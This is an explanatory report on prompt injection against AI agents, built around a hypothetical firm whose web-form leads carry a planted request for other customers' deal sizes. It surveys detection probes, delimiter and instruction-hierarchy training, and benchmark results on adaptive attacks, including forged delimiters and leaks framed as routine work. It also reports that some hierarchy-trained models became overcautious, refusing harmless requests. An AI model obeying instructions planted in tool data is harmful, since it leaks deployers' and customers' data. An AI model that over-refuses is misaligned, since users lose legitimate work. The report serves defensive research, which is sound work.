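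PIShield and J-Lens were better at detecting failed attacks than successful ones. On Gemma, J-Lens detected successful attacks barely better than chance. Gupta and Tembey suggest that models easily recognise and reject blatant injections, while subtler ones leave a weaker trace and have more influence. A firm that relied on such a detector could get many alarms about harmless attempts and miss the dangerous ones. The other three methods did better on successful attacks, perhaps because they measure something closer to how outside text shapes the response.

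The attacks may explain part of this pattern. To get enough successes, the researchers replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions that presented the planted instruction as authoritative. The stronger versions made up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, so a method might have reacted to the added wording. Gupta and Tembey also adapted the five methods to a common format that put the outside text under its own heading in a user message, whereas a CRM agent would receive it as tool text.

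Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, tested the distinction more directly by training one probe to detect an injection and another to predict whether the model would obey it. The first probe detected injections perfectly in all six models. But its score predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the second probe.

Separating the two can avoid blocking legitimate work. In one test, Qwen3-8B had to judge the sentiment of a text and resisted 322 of 500 attacks with no defence. Prompt Guard, which only detects injections, would have blocked all 322 texts. Using both probes together blocked 12.4% of them and let successful attacks through in 1.6% of all cases. The scheduling firm could benefit in the same way, because the visitor who asks about deal sizes may also be a real customer who wants a quote.

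The second probe was less reliable when an attacker could see its scores. In a test with 50 attacks designed to evade it, the probe caught 73.3% of the successful attacks, down from 94.0%, and 24% of all the attacks succeeded without being caught.

Only someone who runs the model can read its activations, so a firm that rents a closed model depends on the vendor to install such a probe. The firm might partly get around this by screening its leads with a small open model, much as it would with an external guard model. When Dong and colleagues fed other models' tool results to one such model, Qwen3-8B, its probe detected injections about as well as those models' own probes did. But a probe on the small model can only detect an injection in a lead. It cannot show whether the firm's own agent will obey the injection, because that depends on the agent's model.

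## Training and redesigning models to keep instructions and data apart

The role probes suggested that a tool label barely changes how a model represents a request. One remedy is to make the label more distinct, and researchers have tried methods ranging from adding punctuation to the prompt to changing the numbers that represent each word. In every method, software first marks which text is data, and the model then has to treat the marked text differently. For the scheduling firm, a good method would keep the agent from obeying the sentence about deal sizes while still letting it act on the visitor's request for a call on Tuesday.

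### Marking text in the prompt

Spotlighting leaves the model as it is and changes only the text it reads. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft proposed three versions in 2024. The simplest puts a marker before and after the outside text and adds an instruction not to obey anything in between. Salesforce advises its developers to do the same with tags. The second puts a marker between all the words, so the visitor's request becomes something like "call^me^on^Tuesday". The third encodes the whole text, for example in base64, and adds an instruction to decode it and treat the result only as information.

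The later versions are harder to fake. A stranger who guesses the closing tag can type it into the comments box to make the rest of the comment appear to be outside the tagged data, but this doesn't remove the marks between the words. Encoding hides the stranger's phrasing most thoroughly, but the model must decode it accurately, and a mistake could change a customer's name or phone number.

Marking the data in a prompt helps some models much more than others. On SEP, tags and a warning greatly improved GPT-4's separation score but did nothing for Gemma-7B. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LTBD*, tested two related prompt defences on Llama 3 8B: a reminder about malicious content, and a repeat of the task after the data. The model obeyed 74.5% of SEP's planted requests with no defence, 75.2% with the reminder and 63.4% with the repeated task. Both defences also made its ordinary answers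 worse. A judge model preferred them to GPT-4 Turbo's 33.8% of the time with no defence, 24.4% with the reminder and 26.8% with the repeated task.

### Learned delimiters

A model first converts each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. The embedding of an ordinary tag reflects how people use the words in it, which may have little to do with trust. LTBD (Learnable Trust-Boundary Delimiters), which Zhao and colleagues published in October 2026, adds four new tokens to mark where the trusted instruction and the outside data each begin and end. Training adjusts only the embeddings of those four tokens. In Llama 3 8B, each embedding has 4,096 numbers, so training adjusts 16,384 of the model's eight billion.

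The researchers first recorded how the undefended model answered each training example with and without an injection. They then trained the delimiters to make the clean answer likely, and to make it more likely than the hijacked one. The results on four open models were:

| Model | SEP attacks that succeed, undefended | With LTBD | Win rate, undefended | With LTBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.5% | 2.0% | 33.8% | 35.7% |
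| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 2.0% | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| Falcon3 7B | 78.5% | 1.6% | 36.0% | 36.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.6% | 1.9% | 37.7% | 41.7% |

The win rates here come from AlpacaFarm, a set of general tasks. Llama 3.1 8B did lose some quality on SEP's own tasks, where its win rate fell from 59.0% to 54.9%. Attacks from another benchmark, CyberSecEval 2, still succeeded up to 12.7% of the time.

The defense depended heavily on where the delimiters were placed. In a simpler version of the training on Llama 3.1 8B, SEP attacks succeeded 33.8% of the time when all four tokens stood at the start of the prompt, and 3.4% when they stood at the boundaries. The model therefore seems to use the tokens as boundaries rather than just being more cautious in general.

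Zhao and colleagues also tested attacks that forged the delimiters in five arrangements, and at most 0.48% of those attacks succeeded. But the training had included the same five arrangements, so this is weak evidence of how well the defense would work against others.

### Training on conflicts between roles

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank system messages above user messages, and user messages above text returned by tools. They divided lower-ranked instructions into aligned ones, which fit the higher-ranked instructions, and misaligned ones, which conflict with them or are unrelated to them.

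For aligned instructions, the researchers took a request for something like a twenty-line poem in Spanish, split it into pieces, and scattered the pieces across the roles. The correct answer was still the whole poem. For misaligned instructions, the correct answer was whatever the model would have written without seeing the instruction. They made one large exception, treating every instruction in web pages and other tool results as misaligned.

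The work by Wallace and colleagues is now old, but it set the pattern for later research. Their training raised the model's robustness by up to 63%, and the model also resisted injections in kinds of tool output that were not in its training data. Its general abilities held up, but it became too cautious in two tests, one of harmless questions about its system message and one of harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues expected more training data to fix this.

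OpenAI has continued with the method, and in *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) it called reliable ranking of instructions a key part of safe deployment. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the rule a precise form. Let B be the set of responses still allowed, which at first contains every possible response. Going down the ranking from system to developer, user and tool, each role i adds a set C_i of responses that would satisfy it:

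B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i, if at least one response is in both sets

B_i = B_{i−1}, otherwise

A lower role can therefore narrow the choices a higher role allows but never overrule that role. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies the same principle to five levels, with tool output at the bottom.

The rule has two awkward results when applied to the lead record. If the deployer has written nothing about other customers' data, the request for deal sizes contradicts no higher instruction, since a reply to the lead could include them, and the rule allows it. If the deployer has forbidden sharing that data, no reply can satisfy both the deployer and every request in the record. The record counts as a single tool message, so read literally, the rule discards all of it, including the call. A sensible model would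 consider each request separately, but the rule doesn't require this. Ranking messages also doesn't establish whether the visitor has any authority, so OpenAI's *Model Spec* separately sets a default that tool text has none.

To train models to follow the rule, Guo and colleagues wrote simple tasks whose results a short Python program can check, such as producing valid JSON or keeping a PIN secret. An attacker model writes a lower-ranked message meant to break the rule, tries it on the model in training, and revises it based on the program's result. Because a program does the grading, the model can't earn a reward by persuading a judge. Some tasks penalise caution. In these, the system message includes a password and states that it isn't confidential, and the model fails if it refuses to reveal it.

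The resulting model, GPT-5-Mini-R, followed the higher-ranked instruction 94.1% of the time on average across 16 tests, up from 84.1% for GPT-5-Mini. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a science test, stayed at 83%. Its win rate in ordinary chat against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%, and its score for how well users like its style fell from 46% to 40%. A company that sells a chatbot would notice these declines, though they are modest.

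Leaving out the tasks that penalise caution raised average robustness slightly, to 95.7%, but cut helpfulness on safety tests from 77.3% to 61.3%, so a developer who looked only at the attack results would have chosen the worse model.

Researchers are still looking for better training examples. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (October 2026) builds them from pairs of text-processing instructions. A Python program for each instruction produces the response, giving one to prefer and one to reject without using a language model to write either.

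This training makes a labelling mistake more dangerous. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained to trust privileged roles gives more influence to any text labelled as privileged. If the scheduling firm's prompt template copies the comments box into the system message, the training makes the model more likely to follow instructions the stranger typed there.

### Structured queries and preference training

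*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares prompt injection to old attacks on the telephone network, in which callers whistled the tone that controlled the switches. Telephone companies fixed the problem by moving control signals off the voice channel. StruQ is likewise meant to give language models two channels, one for the prompt and one for the data.

Its front end, which is ordinary software, joins the prompt and the data using reserved tokens as delimiters, and deletes any copies of those delimiters from the data. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one delimiter from the middle of another could leave a complete one behind. The researchers then trained the model on examples, about half of them normal. In the rest, they added a second instruction to the data, if there was any, sometimes after a fake answer that made the first task look finished. The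 correct output always answered only the instruction in the prompt.

In these 2024 experiments on Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, the success rate of hand-written attacks fell from as high as 96% to at most 2%. The win rate for ordinary answers, as scored by a judge model, rose from 67.2% to 67.6% for Llama and fell from 80.0% to 78.7% for Mistral. Attacks optimised by computer against the model succeeded more often. One that uses the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the text affect the output, still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral. Another, in which a second language model writes the attack, succeeded 9% of the time on Llama and 36% on Mistral.

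Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, traced this weakness to the training objective. StruQ makes the right answer more likely, but a model can write an astronomical number of texts, and raising the probability of one does little to lower the probability of a particular wrong one. SecAlign therefore shows the model both. One of its examples has three parts:

- **Input, x:** an instruction to write a Python function for a task, followed by data that describes the task (checking whether a number is prime) and then asks whether dinosaurs exist.
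- **Preferred response, y_w:** the Python function.
- **Rejected response, y_l:** a statement that dinosaurs are extinct.

No one has to write the attacks by hand. The planted question and the rejected answer both come from another example in the same public dataset. Training then minimises this loss, which comes from a standard method called direct preference optimisation:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y_w | x) ÷ π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π(y_l | x) ÷ π_ref(y_l | x) ) ] )

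π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a response, and π_ref is the probability that the original model assigned to it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the difference in the bracket affects the loss. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the Python function by 5 and lowers that of the dinosaur answer by 45. The bracket is then 50, so β times the bracket is 5 and the loss falls to about 0.007. Comparing the new model with the original discourages it from drifting too far.

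The strongest optimised attack on Llama 3 8B Instruct succeeded 97% of the time with no defence, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign. On Mistral 7B Instruct the figures were 89%, 27% and 1%. These results are also from 2024, and *May I have your Attention?* (2025) is about breaking such fine-tuned defences with attacks that exploit the model's architecture.

The two teams that measured SecAlign's effect on the quality of ordinary answers disagree. Chen and colleagues found no loss in either model. Zhao and colleagues, who were comparing SecAlign with their own method, found that it lowered Llama 3 8B's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 33.8% to 27.0%. Part of the difference may come from the choice of comparison model. Chen and colleagues used davinci003, a much older model that the undefended Llama already beat more than 70% of the time.

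The training pair also helps explain SecAlign's other drawback. Chen and colleagues later used an improved version of the method to build a 70-billion-parameter model, and Hermon and colleagues found that SecAlign training made Llama 3.3 70B ignore far more of the planted requests. In SecAlign's examples, the preferred response proceeds as if the planted instruction weren't there, without mentioning it or warning anyone about it, so a model that leaves the sentence about deal sizes out of a summary is doing what its training rewarded.

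### Rotating the data

ASIDE (Architecturally Separated Instruction-Data Embeddings) gives instructions and data different embeddings. In an ordinary model, the word "call" has the same embedding whether the sales representative or the visitor wrote it, and the model has to infer from context whether the word is part of an instruction or data. With ASIDE, the software marks which tokens are data, and the model rotates their embeddings by 90 degrees before the first layer.

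The rotation takes the numbers in an embedding two at a time and turns each pair (x₁, x₂) into (−x₂, x₁). If embeddings had only two numbers and "call" were (3, 1), it would stay (3, 1) in the representative's request and become (−1, 3) in the lead record. The two vectors have the same length, √10, and are at right angles, since 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0.

Rotation also preserves the relations between data words. The dot product measures how closely two embeddings align. If "phone" were (2, 2), its dot product with "call" would be 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8. After both rotate, "phone" is (−2, 2), and the dot product is still (−1) × (−2) + 3 × 2 = 8. The model can therefore reuse much of what it has learned about how words relate, although it still needs some training to adapt to the rotated text.

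Zverev and colleagues trained ASIDE this way on about 52,000 ordinary examples and no attacks. They compared it with the same models trained on the same examples, with special tokens around the data and a prompt explaining those tokens. The gains below are therefore in addition to any from marking the text.

| Model | SEP separation, standard | With ASIDE | SEP utility, standard | With ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
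| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 81.0% | 38.8% | 39.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 80.9% | 60.3% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 64.1% | 71.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 71.4% | 58.9% | 66.3% |

The paper's abstract slightly overstates the results by describing the gain in separation as "without performance loss". Llama 3.1 8B's utility fell from 70.3% to 63.0%, and its win rate on general tasks fell from 89.3% to 86.6%. Mistral 7B had the largest gain in separation, 44.1 points, but its utility fell from 45.0% to 25.3%. Zverev and colleagues attribute Mistral's drop to a brittle measure, and its win rate rose slightly.

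Protection against actual injections improved less evenly. On BIPIA, a benchmark that hides instructions in emails, web pages and tables, the average success rate of attacks on text tasks fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. On one set of StruQ's attacks, the success rate fell from 47.0% to 8.1% for Qwen3 8B but only from 44.3% to 43.7% for Llama 2 7B.

An earlier design, ISE, added a learned offset to data embeddings instead of rotating them. Its separation scores were no better on average than those of the standard models, and in the Llama 3.1 8B version, instructions and data became less distinct in the later layers. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) instead proposes countering this kind of fading by supplying the role signal again in the model's intermediate layers.

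ASIDE's experiments covered only single exchanges. A CRM agent also rereads its own plans and tool calls, some of which repeat text from a record. If Hunter copies the visitor's sentence into a plan, the software must label the plan as instruction or data, and neither label quite fits because the plan contains both.

### What happens to the request for a call

In all of these methods, software draws the boundary around the whole lead record, so the call and the deal sizes are both inside it. The methods differ in what they teach the model to do with requests inside the boundary.

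| Method | Who marks the lead record | What the model learns about requests inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | The deployer's software, when it builds the prompt | Nothing new; it has only the deployer's written warning |
| LTBD | The software that inserts the four delimiters | To answer as it would have without the injection |
| Instruction hierarchy | The agent software, through the tool label | In 2024, to ignore them; in the 2026 version, to follow them if they are compatible with higher instructions |
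| StruQ and SecAlign | The front end that separates prompt from data | To answer only the request in the prompt |
| ASIDE | The deployer's software, which tells the model what to rotate | Nothing specific; it trains only on ordinary tasks |

If the representative asks for a draft reply, the draft should usually still address the visitor's request for a call. Replying to a message involves responding to what the sender wants, so the model can offer a time on Tuesday without treating the message as a command. But a model trained to ignore instructions in data may ignore this request too.

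If the representative says only "handle this lead", booking the call means acting on the visitor's request. A model that has learned to keep instructions strictly separate from data might reasonably do nothing. The deployer can solve this with a standing instruction to book calls that leads ask for, so that the authority for the booking comes from the deployer rather than the visitor.

None of these methods can correct a wrong label, such as the user label on comments that an employee has pasted into the chat.

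### The case that models can learn separation

The firm's software can identify with certainty which text came from the web form, so training only has to make the model use that information.

ASIDE provides the clearest evidence that models can use such a signal. Its training data contained no attacks, so the models can't have improved by memorising them. Zverev and colleagues also gave the planted requests the embeddings of instructions in a trained ASIDE model, changing nothing else. The model then carried out nearly twice as many of the requests.

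OpenAI's results suggest that what a model learns in this training can carry over to very different tasks. OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini-R on small puzzles about formats (such as valid JSON), banned words and passwords. The model's score then rose from 44% to 100% on an internal set of attacks that tried to make an agent send malicious emails and do other harm. However, the attacks were fixed in advance.

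These gains also required training few parameters. LTBD trains four tokens, and SecAlign adjusts less than 0.5% of the model's weights. Developers have put far more effort into making models follow instructions than into teaching them whose instructions to follow, so today's failures may be partly due to how little developers have worked on the second problem.

### Plain conflicts and learned shortcuts

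*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that models often failed to put the system message ahead of the user's request, even when nobody was attacking them. In a typical case, the system message requires at least ten sentences, and the user asks for a blog post about a trip to Japan in fewer than five. The study tested six models from 2024 on 1,200 such conflicts over length, language, capital letters and keywords. The models followed these rules 75% to 91% of the time when there was no conflict. When there was a conflict, the average rate at which they obeyed the system message ranged from 9.6% (Qwen2.5 7B) to 45.8% (GPT-4o mini).

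The models' default tendencies seemed to affect their output more than the ranking of roles did. All six, for instance, favored lowercase over capitals, whichever role the lowercase instruction came from. Geng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on four kinds of conflict, and it improved unevenly on the other two, though they describe the training as minimal.

These conflicts are quite different from an instruction that a stranger has put in a lead record. A user who asks for a short post may be happy to get one, and many people would expect the model to follow the later, more specific request. Labelling the two rules and stating which took priority raised GPT-4o mini's score to 80.7%, so part of the problem was that the models didn't treat the roles as a ranking. In OpenAI's own test of conflicts between system and user, which uses different cases, GPT-5-Mini followed the system message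 84% of the time before the special training and 95% after it.

Shortcut learning is a more serious objection, because it could make a defence look better than it is. Wang and colleagues showed that models trained to separate roles had partly learned to identify them by the type of task and by closeness to the start of the text. In one example, Llama 3 8B was instructed in the system message to grant access only if the user's text contained a certain password. The user asked it to check the grammar of the sentence "Access Granted" and print it if correct, and the model printed it. Grammar checking resembled the tasks in system messages during training, so the model apparently treated the request as privileged.

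Adding examples with the system and user texts swapped raised resistance to one set of attempts to extract the system prompt from 33% to 96%, and to a set of hijacking attempts from 33% to 72%. But the position shortcut remained, and Wang and colleagues expect that patching shortcuts one by one will only uncover new ones. They blame the prompt format, in which a few marker tokens at the boundary are the only sign of a change of role.

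They propose strengthening that sign. A model gives every token a position number, and they leave a large gap in the numbering between the system text and the user text, so each user token carries some evidence of its role. They report that this reduced the model's reliance on shortcuts. ASIDE follows the same reasoning, since its rotation marks every data token and a stranger can't undo it by adding text.

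Guo and colleagues offer partial evidence that larger models can go by more than a message's wording. Wang and colleagues' GPT-3.5 model kept refusing even when the system message lifted its limits, but GPT-5-Mini-R does respond to such permission. When the higher-ranked message allowed what the user asked for, such as revealing a PIN, it behaved correctly in 100% of one set of cases and 90% of another. It also became better at resisting users who forged a system message to give themselves authority. A model that relied only on wording would have trouble doing both. Testing the same sentence in both roles, as Wang and colleagues did, would make the evidence more convincing.

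In July 2024, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o mini with instruction-hierarchy training, security researcher Johann Rehberger tested it and concluded that system instructions are "still not a security boundary", as Willison reported in *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*. Chen and colleagues found that only 1% of simple attacks telling the same model to ignore its earlier instructions succeeded. These findings are compatible because a model can resist the best-known wording almost every time and still fail against others.

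Rehberger advised against relying on system instructions alone to protect data or control sensitive tools. Wallace and colleagues, who developed the hierarchy, wrote that their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks. They also suggested using other safeguards alongside the training, such as asking the user to approve certain actions.

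## How reliable the distinction is against an attacker

A model can ignore almost every injection in a test and still be unsafe to connect to a public form. Anyone can fill in the scheduling firm's quote form for free, and a visitor whose first attempt fails can reword it and try again. Whether the agent is reliable enough depends on who is attacking and how many tries they get, and published figures come from tests that differ widely on both.

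### Three ways to count failures

The simplest measure is the attack success rate on a fixed test, which is the share of attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wanted. Researchers write the attacks in advance and run them all against the agent. The test is easy to run and makes models easy to compare, but it represents an attacker who copies an old attack from the internet and never checks whether it worked.

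A more demanding measure is how well a defence resists an adaptive attacker, who designs or adjusts attacks for that defence. The tester sets a number of attempts and counts a scenario as lost if any of them succeeds. The two measures can give very different results. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, resisted nearly all of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's original emails but almost none of those from their adaptive attacker.

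The third measure is the chance that at least one of many attack attempts succeeds. Firms usually need to know this, because a single success may be enough to leak their deal sizes.

Whichever measure they use, researchers need a control. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, run each attack alongside a harmless version of the same text and subtract:

advantage = (violation rate with the attack) − (violation rate with the harmless text)

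Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54.0% of emails with a false authorisation, but that was only 4.2 points higher than its reply rate to neutral emails. Alpay and Alpay tested two very small models, so their rates are weak evidence about current agents. They also warn that a test without failures doesn't prove an agent is safe. Their software looks for an exact marker in the output, so it would miss a secret that the model paraphrased.

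### A thousand attempts at 0.1%

Suppose that each hostile form has a probability p of succeeding. It fails with probability 1 − p, and n forms all fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. So:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each malicious form independently has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, an attacker who submits 100 forms has about a 10% chance of at least one success. The chance rises to about 63% after 1,000 forms (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and over 99% after 5,000. A short script could submit 1,000 forms in an afternoon if nothing limits the rate.

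Real attempts are not independent, although the formula assumes that each has the same chance of success whatever happened before. The 0.1% might mean that one wording in 1,000 always works against the model and the other 999 never do. An attacker who tried all 1,000 wordings would then be certain to succeed, while one who repeated a failed wording 1,000 times would never succeed. An attacker who learns from each failure can also do much better than the formula predicts.

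Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 as an agent that operated a computer through its graphical interface. VentureBeat reported that, without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% after 200 attempts. If attempts had been independent, that chance would have passed 78% after eight. Extra attempts presumably added less and less because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others.

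With safeguards on, the figure after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts even without safeguards. A single "injection rate" for a model therefore means little unless the developer also states what the agent was doing.

Attacks may still succeed occasionally even if none did in a test. If n independent attempts all fail, a tester can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below 3 ÷ n, which is 1.5% for 200 attempts. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% at the same confidence would take about 3,000 failed attempts with no successes, more than many published tests contain.

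### From AgentDojo to attackers that revise

AgentDojo, released in 2024, became the usual fixed test for agents. It simulates an office suite with email and calendar, a bank, a travel service and a Slack workspace. It pairs ordinary tasks with malicious ones in more than 900 combinations and places the injections where outside text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. Software then checks whether the agent sent the message or moved the money, so nobody has to judge the agent's wording. But the attacks are public, so a developer can train against them.

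Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, kept AgentDojo's settings but replaced its attacks with automated ones that improve through trial and error. They compared two methods on 80 pairs of tasks. One adjusts the attack text using the model's gradients, so the attacker needs a copy of the model's weights. In the other, a language model writes an injection, a second model scores how close the agent came to obeying it, and the first model revises it. This method requires only the ability to run the target.

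The second method succeeded 45.2% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, compared with 24.1% for the gradient method. That is bad news for firms that rely on a vendor keeping its model's weights secret. GPT-5 was far more robust, with attacks succeeding about 5% of the time on average. Hofer and colleagues also report a 30% chance of at least one success against GPT-5 in four attempts. Four attempts at 5% can't give more than a 20% chance, so the two figures can't come from the same set of attempts and are best read as a rough range.

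Attacks that Hofer and colleagues developed on the small open models did not work on GPT-5, so an attacker might need access to the real target or something close to it. But the emails that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian developed against Claude Sonnet 4.6 often worked unchanged on Gemini and GPT models. Whether an attack transfers may therefore depend more on the gap between weak and strong models than on which company made them.

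An attacker who fills in the quote form usually can't see what the agent does with it. They can instead test the attack on a rented copy of the same model, or set up their own account with the same CRM vendor, as Noma's researchers did for ForcedLeak. They would still have to guess the instructions the firm gave the agent.

Hofer and colleagues single out an earlier study of automated attacks on agents, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the 12 were near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original rates were accurate for attackers who didn't know the defence was there.

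Public red-teaming competitions recruit people to adapt attacks to the models being tested. Hofer and colleagues cite a large recent one that found vulnerable agents in every family of models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, runs such contests regularly and collects the best attacks into a benchmark that developers use on new models. People adapted these attacks to earlier models, so they are a fixed test when Gray Swan replays them against a later one, though a much harder test than AgentDojo.

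### The Framing Gap

*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, August 2026) examined how much wording alone can matter. An agent had to summarise a web page while holding a made-up secret, which it was instructed to send to only one trusted site. The page was altered to include a request to send the secret elsewhere. An attack counted as a success only if the agent leaked the secret when reading the altered page but not when reading a clean copy.

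Larger models did better against ten kinds of plainly worded attack. Llama 3.1 8B leaked in 19.5% of trials, GPT-4o mini in 10.0% and GPT-4o in none, though these attacks alone are not enough to show that GPT-4o is safe.

The researchers then presented the same leak as a routine part of the job. GPT-4o leaked the secret in 40.0% of these trials, including every trial with two of the eight wordings. GPT-4o mini leaked it in 62.5% of trials overall but never with one of those two wordings, so a wording that always fails on one model can work every time on another.

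The average also doesn't account for how easily an attacker can try several wordings. Rahman and Kim rewrote one of the strongest versions five times. Some rewrites never worked and others always did, and the average success rate was 52%. An attacker who picked three of the five at random would have had about a 96% chance of including one that worked.

A further test compared GPT-4o's leak rate with and without the rule about confidentiality. The rate was 31.9% with the rule and 38.1% without it, a difference within the variation between runs. If the model had recognised a forbidden request and been talked out of refusing, removing the rule should have made the attacks far more successful. The model seems instead to have taken the page's demand as part of its task. For the scheduling firm, that means a request for deal sizes doesn't have to look like a request for confidential information.

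These results have some major limitations. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the 96% figure comes from five rewrites, each tried ten times. The researchers also wrote thirteen attacks from scratch, using new pretexts, and these failed in all 130 trials, so most of the attacker's advantage came from starting with a page that already worked. The ChatGPT product also resisted all 48 valid attempts. The researchers couldn't find out why, but the product may have used a better model, or other software around the model may have stopped the attack.

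A falling success rate for familiar attacks is weak evidence of reliability. In the study, bigger models had become better at refusing requests that looked like attacks, but this did little to protect them from the same requests in more ordinary words.

### What the system cards report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), a report on how the company tested the model, gives results for an automated attacker called GPT-Red. OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, rewarding it for attacks that worked, and also uses it to train the models it attacks.

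GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injection attempts, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about an eighteenth of the earlier rate. At these average rates per attempt, and if attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 18 attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol and about 330 on GPT-6 Astra.

Direct attacks succeed much less often than indirect ones. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, they succeeded about 0.05% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The direct figure is the wrong one for a vendor to quote to a company with a web form, because a stranger's text reaches the agent through a tool, which makes any attack in it indirect.

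OpenAI has also dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models get nearly everything right. The high scores reflect progress, but they also mean the tests can no longer be used to tell which model is safer.

As an outside check, Gray Swan's benchmark tested GPT-6 Astra with 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's contests in early 2026. The attacks were designed to make agents steal or destroy data, take over systems or make unauthorised payments while writing code, operating computers or calling tools. With OpenAI's safeguards on, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

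Anthropic reports lower figures. The Decoder reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 in Gray Swan's benchmark had a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of what an attacker might try, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%. Digital Applied (2026) reported that adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts allowed per scenario.

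Another outside test, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, ranks the models differently. It takes professional tasks from an existing benchmark, GDPval, and adds attacks based on ones the company's researchers have found in real products. For the leaderboard, PromptArmor runs every model at medium effort and sets k at 5, which normally means five attempts per case.

| Model | Gray Swan: at least one success in 15 attempts | FrontierBreach: attack success |
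|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | 7.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | | 10.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | | 4.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | | 2.4% |

On Gray Swan's benchmark, Opus 5 looks about four times as safe as GPT-6 Astra. On FrontierBreach it looks slightly worse, but the margins of error are about four points either way, so the two could be equal. OpenAI and Anthropic may have used different selections of Gray Swan's attacks or different safeguards, so the first column is better for comparing models from the same company.

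PromptArmor sells security services and advertises its benchmark as having the highest attack success rates on frontier models, so it has a reason to favour attacks that work. This matters little to a firm that wants to know the worst case, but the figures don't estimate how often an ordinary hostile message would succeed.

### Are newer models better?

AI agents can mostly tell instructions from data when under attack, and they have improved greatly, though the size of the improvement depends on who ran the test. GPT-Red's success rate fell by a factor of 18 between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, while attack success rates on Gray Swan's benchmark and FrontierBreach fell by factors of about three and four, respectively. OpenAI trains its models against the GPT-Red approach, so they have practiced resisting that kind of attack. The outside results are a better guide to how a new model will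 handle unfamiliar attackers.

Buying a model from the newest family doesn't guarantee the same gain. OpenAI also sells GPT-6 Sol, which resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). If OpenAI used the same test throughout, GPT-6 Sol failed almost 14 times as often as GPT-6 Astra and only about a quarter less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. A firm whose vendor has "upgraded to GPT-6" should therefore ask which GPT-6 model the vendor uses.

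FrontierBreach, where lower scores are better, has similar surprises. Grok 4.7 improved to 33.3% from Grok 4.5's 91.4%, but Claude Fable 5.2 did no better than Opus 5, and Kimi K3.1 Pro did worse (50.0%) than Kimi K3 (31.4%). Developers evidently have to work on resistance to injection specifically, and a model that becomes more capable in other ways can get worse at resisting it.

A careless attacker will therefore usually fail against the best current models, but none of the results supports treating a lead's comments as harmless. Even at GPT-6 Astra's attack success rate of 0.21%, an agent that read 1,000 hostile forms would follow the injected instructions in about two of them on average. That average is the same whether or not the attacks succeed independently of one another, but if they don't, the successes may come in clusters.

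### How close the tests come to a CRM

AgentDojo's bank and office suite share some features with a CRM, such as private records and outgoing email. FrontierBreach comes closer because its tasks are long and resemble paid work, like analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. Its attackers also try to steal data and manipulate systems. But neither gives a separate result for leads, cases or accounts.

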